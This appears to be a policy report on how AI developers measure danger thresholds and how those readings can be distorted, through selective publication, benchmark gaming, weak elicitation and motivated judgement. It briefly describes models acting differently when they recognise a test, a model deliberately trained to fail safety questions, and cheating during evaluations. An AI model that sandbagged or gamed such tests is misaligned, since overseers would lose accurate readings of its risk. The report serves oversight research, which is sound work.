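In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a model tested only on checkable tasks could seem closer to automating research than it is.

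Naam takes this argument further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He argues that the tasks models complete in practice are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He is right that real work is messier than the tests. But usage data depends on which tasks employees chose to hand over and how well they explained them, so it probably understates what a model can do with expert elicitation, which is what matters for a safety threshold.

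How well a proxy test measures a dangerous capability depends on the danger. Cyberattacks are fairly easy to test directly, because an attack on a copy of a real browser either works or doesn't. Astra's rating rested partly on demonstrations of this kind. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and research automation is hard to test directly because it happens across a whole company over months.

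Kasirzadeh adds that thresholds apply to one model at a time. Several models that are each below a threshold could exceed it when combined, and testing each one alone would not reveal this.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The leading models outperform experts in written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but the danger that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their thresholds is that a model will help an inexperienced person succeed in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked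 their answers. For eight weeks, the participants worked on their own on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, made no difference, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

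The trial was large for its kind, but too few people succeeded for it to be precise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

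To get more from the data, the researchers combined results from all the tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the outcome. It suggests that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also had more people than the group without it at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models probably helped somewhat, but the range includes both no benefit and a large one.

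Suppose a company defined "significant" help as raising success by at least half. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which matches the published range well, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the models met that threshold and a 13 per cent chance that they more than doubled success. With this evidence, a developer that must show its model is below the threshold could not do so, while one that acts only after finding its model above the threshold could go ahead. The decision therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy put that burden on the company until February 2026.

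The trial's result may also partly reflect how poorly participants used the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could have analysed photographs of their work. In the task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker with more practice might have got much more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also did not test the whole danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

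The trial was also slow. Its participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A threshold has to apply to the model a company is about to release, but a trial that takes almost eight months to run and publish can inform the release decision only with results from an older and weaker model.

### Tests that the models have outgrown

Once two AI models have both reached the upper limit of a test, it can't show which is more capable. AI tests reach this limit quickly. Anthropic's "most concrete task-based evaluations" for automated research had done so by August 2026, according to the Risk Report quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

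The problem was visible months earlier. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the company's set. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 a 190-fold one and the older Opus 4.5 a 252-fold one, so the score ranks Opus 4.6 below its predecessor. Such a score can keep rising, but it is no longer much evidence of whether a model can replace a researcher.

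When such tests stop being informative, a company has to rely on more subjective evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 case that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the tests were saturated, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of them had never directly answered whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, had less than an even chance of being able to do that work within three months.

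Opinions can also be far from the measured effect. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

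Two measures of the same model can also disagree. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of its other models on a general index of test scores, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But it was 12.5 percentage points ahead of Mythos 5 on the test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to improve its general skills. If so, the general index would have missed most of the change that mattered for the threshold.

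Harder tests are the obvious remedy, and METR added some in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But METR has to find out how long each task takes a person, so it must pay skilled people for weeks to time a task that lasts weeks. If horizons double every four months, the longest tasks need to become eight times as long each year to keep up. The update describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

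### How early would a developer have to act?

A developer can allow for some of these errors by acting before a reading reaches the threshold. To estimate how early it should act, suppose the threshold is a 16-hour time horizon, which a common red line might use, and the developer wants to act before the true horizon reaches it. The time horizon of the developer's best model doubles every four months, and the developer tests it every three months.

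1. Growth between tests. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling, so the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, before the next test. The developer must act if the true horizon is 16 / 1.68, or about 9.5 hours.
2. Incomplete elicitation. Assume that testers draw out only two-thirds of the true horizon, a shortfall of 1.5 times. A model with a true horizon of 9.5 hours then gives a reading of 9.5 / 1.5, or about 6.3 hours.
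3. Random error. METR's "factor of 2 in both directions" corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. On a bell curve, 5 per cent of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. That is 0.82 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.77. To keep the chance of a miss at 5 per cent, the developer must act at a reading of 6.3 / 1.77, or about 3.6 hours.

The developer therefore has to respond at less than a quarter of its published threshold. If the random error were as large as the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard scoring implies, that response point would fall below 3 hours.

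Acting this early produces false alarms. The table gives the chance that a single test leads to action for models still some way from the threshold.

| True horizon | Time until it reaches 16 hours | Chance of action if elicitation falls short by 1.5 times | Chance of action if elicitation is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 months | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 8 months | 20% | 62% |
| 5.7 hours | 6 months | 56% | 91% |
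| 8 hours | 4 months | 87% | 99% |
| 9.5 hours | 3 months | 95% | over 99% |

Only the model in the last row needs action before the next test. In the other cases the developer could safely have waited, yet it would act one time in five on a model that was eight months away. Unnecessary action would be more common if testers elicited capabilities better than assumed, because the margin for poor elicitation would not be needed. Claude Opus 4.5 would have triggered the alert in 2025, based on METR's first published figure of 4 hours 49 minutes.

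The developer can reduce the margin by testing more often or more precisely. Monthly tests would raise the trigger from 3.6 to about 5.1 hours, although METR needs at least a week or two for each test. Halving the random error instead would raise the trigger to about 4.8 hours, but would take about four times as many tasks.

A margin of this kind can't make up for tasks that don't resemble the danger, because nobody knows how many hours to subtract. The 1.5 in the second step is also an assumption, since a tester who knew exactly how much ability the test had missed could correct the reading. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its fixed buffer in 2024. About two weeks earlier, Kasirzadeh had argued for a larger buffer, on the principle that those who want to go ahead should have to show it is safe.

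### Exact numbers and vague words

A policy can set an exact threshold, but the measurement compared with it may be imprecise. If the threshold were 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard scoring and above it under the two other scoring rules. The outcome also depends on how the policy treats confidence intervals. If a developer had to act unless the whole interval was below 16 hours, it would have to act on Sol even under the standard scoring, because that interval extends to 40 hours. If it had to act only once the whole interval was above 16 hours, it would not have to act even on the 71-hour estimate, because that interval starts at 13 hours.

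A fixed numerical threshold therefore needs a fixed rule for comparing test results with it. Before the test, the developer would have to publish the set of tasks, the required success rate, how it will treat cheating, and which end of the confidence interval counts. Otherwise it could make these choices after seeing the results, and so decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The Basel Committee's traffic light has such a rule, so anyone can calculate how often it penalises an accurate model.

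The number also needs a justification. Kasirzadeh criticised Anthropic's first policy for defining a catastrophe by figures such as thousands of deaths without rigorously justifying them, and warned that companies could argue for a higher figure to avoid scrutiny. A sixteen-hour threshold would be open to the same criticism, because nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that point.

For this reason, developers may reasonably prefer thresholds stated in words. A phrase like "significantly help" lets experts set aside a broken test, much as METR set aside its own numbers for Sol. But sampling error, poor elicitation and the mismatch between test and danger still affect a company's judgment that help was not significant. Without a numerical threshold, nobody can calculate how likely the company was to miss a dangerous model, or tell whether it left a margin for error. METR could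 show that its measurement was unreliable because it had published an interval and three ways of scoring, but outsiders have nothing comparable to check when a company gives its verdict only in words.

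## How could a developer bend its own reading, and is there evidence that any has?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer deliberately falsified a reading for one of its own thresholds. There is evidence that developers have picked flattering results for a public ranking, where a high score helps sell the model, and that commercial pressure has affected safety tests. Developers have also published bad news about themselves that outsiders probably would never have found. But outsiders rarely get the records they would need to catch a false reading, so the lack of a proven case is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem.

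A developer can bend its own reading without anyone lying. Deleting a high score is deliberate manipulation, but motivated judgement is harder to notice, even for the person doing it. Suppose a team repeats any test that gives an alarming result and accepts the second result, but never repeats a reassuring one. Each repeat looks like extra care, but if the model is dangerous enough to give an alarming result in 80 per cent of tests, the team will end up with an alarming result only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). OpenAI's framework contains a mild version of this asymmetry, because a high score on an automated test is more likely than a low one to lead to a deep dive. That is reasonable for a screening test, provided the company sets the screening score low enough to compensate.

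### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to get worse once people have a reason to move it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed this in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had broken down. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). A more precise version appears in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025):

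G = M + ξ

Here G is the goal, M is the measure that people are trying to raise, and ξ is the gap between them. For a safety threshold, G could be how far a model's real ability lies below the threshold, and M how far below it the model appears in tests. If ξ is negative, the model looks safer than it is. Keeping only the cases in which M is above some value m represents pressure on the measure, and a higher m represents more pressure. Under the strong form of the law, the average G among those cases falls as m rises.

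Even ordinary test errors make good readings tend to overstate safety. Suppose real safety margins and test errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. A model that tests two units safer than average is then expected to be only one unit safer. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of the real margins, the model is expected to be only 0.4 units safer.

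El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing a measure further can harm the goal it stands for if very large gaps between the two are common enough. A developer could cause such harm by training a model to fail the biology questions in a known test. The model would then look safe, the developer would drop safeguards that no longer seemed necessary, and the public would be worse off than if nobody had run the test.

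### Seven places where a reading can shift

A developer that measures its own model makes at least seven choices that can change the reading or the threshold. An outsider would need a different set of records to check each one.

| Choice | How it can favour the developer | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Which test to use | The tasks miss what the model does best | The tests the developer named beforehand, and its reasons for dropping any |
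| Elicitation effort | The model gets poor tools, few attempts or little time | The tools, attempts and staff time, or access to repeat the test with better ones |
| Model version and date | The developer tests an early or altered version | Proof that the tested and released files match, and the dates of all tests |
| Scoring rule | Doubtful successes count as failures | Full records of the attempts, and a rule fixed before the test |
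| Borderline results | Staff explain away high scores and accept low ones | Every result in order, and any internal disagreement |
| What to publish | Only reassuring results appear | A list of every test the developer started |
| Wording of the threshold | The model no longer meets the description | Both versions, and the model's results under each |

Poor elicitation may be the hardest kind of distortion to detect from the score alone. Reviewers can check for it by comparing how the company ran its danger tests with how it got the results it advertises. If a model had a hundred attempts and excellent tools when it set a coding record, but three attempts and no tools in a cybersecurity test, the company would need to explain the difference.

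Time pressure can also weaken a test without anyone planning it. In 2024, three OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to Ayag, in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the stress on staff. In 2026, Anthropic warned investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

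A developer could show that it tested the model it released by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Dates are harder to check. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public. A slow determination therefore postpones the deadline. To detect such a delay, an outsider would need to know both when the company made the determination and when staff first saw the worrying result.

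The scoring rule alone can decide the outcome, as METR showed by counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. When the threshold is a phrase rather than a number, interpretation matters just as much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He writes that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it.

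Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is genuine. Suppose a red line is a time horizon of 16 hours, and a model's true horizon is 20. With the factor-of-two uncertainty that METR describes, a single test has about a 26 per cent chance of giving a reading below 16 hours. If the developer runs five tests with different sets of tasks, the chance that at least one reading falls below the line is about 78 per cent, and the developer could publish only that one. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but that promise doesn't cover a test that staff never put in the report. If the developer had to enter each test in a public register before running it, readers would know about the other four.

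Rewording is the easiest change to see because the threshold is public, but readers still have to find it. Obsolete reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, its main version history did not flag the change. A marked-up comparison linked on the same page did. Thezvi noticed that version 3.0 of the policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and wondered whether Anthropic had removed cyber operations because its model would pass every test. Readers would need the model's results under the old policy to check this guess.

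Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this significantly limits its ability to assess its models' safety.

### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-documented case of developers choosing among their results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a score for each AI model's strength. Developers want a high score here because a high rank brings publicity, whereas they would want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

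*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model, saw the scores, and made only the best version public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The highest of several scores tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because some get lucky with the voters.

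To show that a developer can get a higher score by entering a model more than once and keeping the best result, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would beat their average by about 21 points through luck alone.

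Arena disputed much of this. It said the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen arbitrarily how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

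Arena has a point about the simulation, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Neither side is neutral, because several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as they acknowledged, and Arena was defending its own product. Both sides accept that choosing the best of many versions raises the score at first, but they disagree about how much and for how long.

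New votes gradually remove the luck, but they don't show whether the tested model is the one people can use. The version of Llama 4 that did well on the site was one Meta had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added to the site the version Meta had released for download. New votes don't reveal the discarded scores either. Arena thinks private testing helps developers find their best model, but Willison objects that it encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

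Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), the score of a privately tested model stays preliminary after release until enough new votes come in. If a developer offers a model on the site before its general release, the rules that Arena (2026) published in April require the developer to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can be retested. Developers can still test many unreleased versions privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time.

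A developer could use the same method on a danger test and keep the version, or the test, with the lowest score. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because they appeared on a public website. Only a company's staff can count the tests it runs internally.

### Public thresholds, private tests

Publishing a test lets outsiders judge whether it measures the danger, but it also lets developers train for it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its other skills improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard does not represent the live ranking because it is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model. That may be true, but many tests for dangerous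 abilities are also fixed sets of tasks.

A developer that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the related abilities. Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the official test because it knew the driving pattern in advance. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this kind of cheating, but then the public can't tell whether the tasks are irrelevant, too easy or badly marked. Full publication may be impossible in biology anyway, since a realistic task can contain dangerous information.

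A threshold can be published without helping a developer cheat, as long as the exact tasks stay secret. Schools similarly publish an exam's syllabus and pass mark but not its questions.

For AI, a third party could hold the tasks and publish the scoring rule, a description of what the tasks cover and a few samples. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set before the test, then release the tasks once it stopped using them. Anyone could then confirm that it had not changed the tasks after seeing the results, and judge how good they were. Independent experts with security clearance could inspect any tasks too dangerous to release.

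The tasks may not stay secret for long once testing begins, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives every question a tester sends. Singh and colleagues point out that developers on Chatbot Arena can collect all the questions put to models they host themselves. A third party would therefore need either new tasks for each test, which are expensive to make, or a copy of the model on computers the developer can't monitor.

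### When does it pay to declare?

Suppose a company has a worrying result and cares only about money. It can declare the alert level and pay for the response, or hide the result and risk a penalty. Declaring pays only if

p × F > C

where p is the chance that someone discovers and proves the deception, F is the penalty, and C is the cost of the response.

For example, a company with a revenue run rate of $47 billion would earn that much in a year at its current pace, or about $3.92 billion a month. If declaring delays a model by a month and costs 5 per cent of that month's revenue, C is about $196 million. The table compares this with several penalties, including fines of $1 million and 3 per cent of turnover, roughly the maximums in Californian and EU law on AI respectively.

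| Penalty for hiding the result | Amount | Chance of detection above which declaring pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $1 million | None: hiding pays even if detection is certain |
| 3% of turnover, at the current run rate | $1.41 billion | 14% |
| 3% of turnover, if the previous year's was $4.6 billion | $138 million | None: hiding pays even if detection is certain |
| 3% of turnover at the current run rate, plus 1% off a market value of $1 trillion | $11.41 billion | 1.7% |

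The company would earn the amount of the fixed fine in about 11 minutes. The percentage fine is a much better deterrent because it grows with the company, so the required chance of detection stays at 14 per cent. But this holds only if the fine and the cost of delay depend on the same revenue, and AI companies grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A fine based on the previous year's turnover could be smaller than the cost of a month's delay.

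The 5 per cent is a guess, and the real cost could be higher. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. With a three-month delay at the same monthly cost, declaring would make financial sense only if the chance of detection were above 42 per cent.

The inequality includes only the fine, not the damage to the company's reputation. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. If news of a hidden result cut such a company's value by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $10 billion, about seven times the larger fine. This possible loss is why the last row of the table differs so much from the others.

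Investors might also sue a company that told them a model was below a threshold while hiding evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Such a warning may help a company that honestly misread a result, but it would probably help much less if the company had hidden the result.

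Employees are the people most likely to expose a hidden result. In its policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, accept anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and protect those who complain from retaliation. If all 200 recognised a false reading and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the combined chance would be 18 per cent, only just enough for the larger fine to deter the company.

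That fear may exist at OpenAI. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, who said it had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's account of the dispute, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), includes no claim that OpenAI falsified a reading.

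Fines and whistleblowers do little about motivated judgement. Staff who sincerely believe a convenient result have nothing to report, and a regulator would struggle to prove bad faith.

### What the companies have admitted

The closest thing to an admission of falsified results concerns Llama 4's scores on capability tests. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. So at least one major developer bent its published numbers when a good score mattered. Hiding a dangerous ability would be a much more serious deception, and LeCun's account is not evidence that Meta did so. But a hidden danger would also be harder to discover than the problem with Llama 4, which people noticed almost immediately after its release,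 because safeguards on the public product may keep them from seeing what the model can do.

Other companies have published results that made them look bad. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of troubling behaviour by its models during testing, and said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its contractor filters and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra also went against the companies' short-term interests. A company that routinely hid bad results would probably have hidden some of these.

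Candour can also serve a company, since warnings in a prospectus give some protection against lawsuits. In November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

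The disclosures are better evidence against deliberate falsification than against motivated judgement. They show that Anthropic and OpenAI will sometimes publish results their staff recognise as bad, but a team that has persuaded itself a borderline result is safe doesn't think it has anything to disclose.

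## Does outside measurement make the reading independent?

Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet, so they should find it easier than company staff to recognise an unwelcome result. But they may depend on the company for access, money, future work and permission to publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI allowed more outside scrutiny than before, and METR used its access to show that one of Anthropic's safety arguments was weak. The companies still chose their evaluators, controlled what the evaluators saw and kept the power to declare an alert level. The best evidence on whether better arrangements make evaluators more honest comes from factories in India.

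### Six questions about an evaluator

People call an evaluator "independent" for quite different reasons. Six questions help to separate them:

1. Who selects the evaluator? A company with a choice can pick a lenient one.
2. Who pays? An evaluator that needs the company's next contract has a reason to please it.
3. Who controls access? A team with four days and a finished model will find less than a team with two months and the training records.
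4. Who designs the test? The designer can leave out whatever the model does best.
5. Who may publish? An alarming result does the public little good if the company can suppress it.
6. Who declares the level? If the company does, it can overrule the evaluator's reading.

A good answer to some of these questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the government decided what pollution auditors had to measure, received their reports directly and could punish the factories they audited. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and many of the reports were false.

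### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the state regulator. The original rules sensibly barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

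Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
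- **Central payment.** A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

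The colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the limit, including 73 per cent that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant. Chinese cities' pollution figures had also clustered just below a limit, but in Gujarat the researchers had a second measurement that proved the readings were false.

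The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found that firms working under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants they had not chosen and were not paid by, so the improvement was not just due to better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors put 39 per cent of their particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

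Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where it found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, compared with over 70 per cent where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Accurate readings seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

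The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because the first three began together. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, so the bonus probably had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The researchers also warn that the gains might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom.

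### What AI could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that pays evaluators a fixed fee whatever they find.

Random assignment is harder because there are so few evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and only some of those can test for any one danger. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's tools and records. Where this takes a long time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. Even with only three or four qualified biology evaluators, a lottery would stop a developer from picking the most accommodating one.

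Back-checks could work better for AI than for factories in one respect, because a second team could test an exact copy of the same model. In the factory scheme, a college engineer arrived days after the auditor, when emissions might have changed. But two honest AI teams may still disagree, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of cheating. The rate of checking would also have to be higher. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, a team that audited 15 plants and falsified every report would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one back-check that year (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that tested three models a year would have a 51 per cent chance of none (0.8³).

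The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy, and it might do harm. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a gap between their readings was an error. An AI evaluator that invents a better way to draw out a model's abilities will get a higher reading than the team checking it, and would lose a bonus that depended on the two readings agreeing.

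### METR checks Anthropic's argument

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model. METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any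 number.

The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key table described the abilities in question as ones "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave an answer other than "unlikely" at first. Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five was the employee who had never directly answered. Rechecking only the worrying answers, like repeating only the alarming tests, can bias the result towards reassurance. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

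METR had a more general objection to such surveys. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge the effect on their own work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a danger short of full automation. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research, and this could speed up progress enormously. Finally, METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an argument for this.

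METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The review is therefore a limited guide to release decisions, because an unreleased model has no record of public use.

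METR expected Anthropic to make two small corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR wrote an updated version of its review on that assumption. The updated version drops the two objections those corrections would resolve and keeps the more serious ones about the survey and the reasoning.

The table compares the review with the two systems in Gujarat.

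| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Not Anthropic, though AI companies give METR some free computing |
| Who controls access? | The plant, which knew the date of each visit | The same, but back-checks were unannounced | Anthropic |
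| Who designs the test? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic designed the survey; METR chose how to judge it |
| Who may publish? | The auditor had to report to the regulator | The same | METR, unless Anthropic used its veto |
| Who declares the result? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic |

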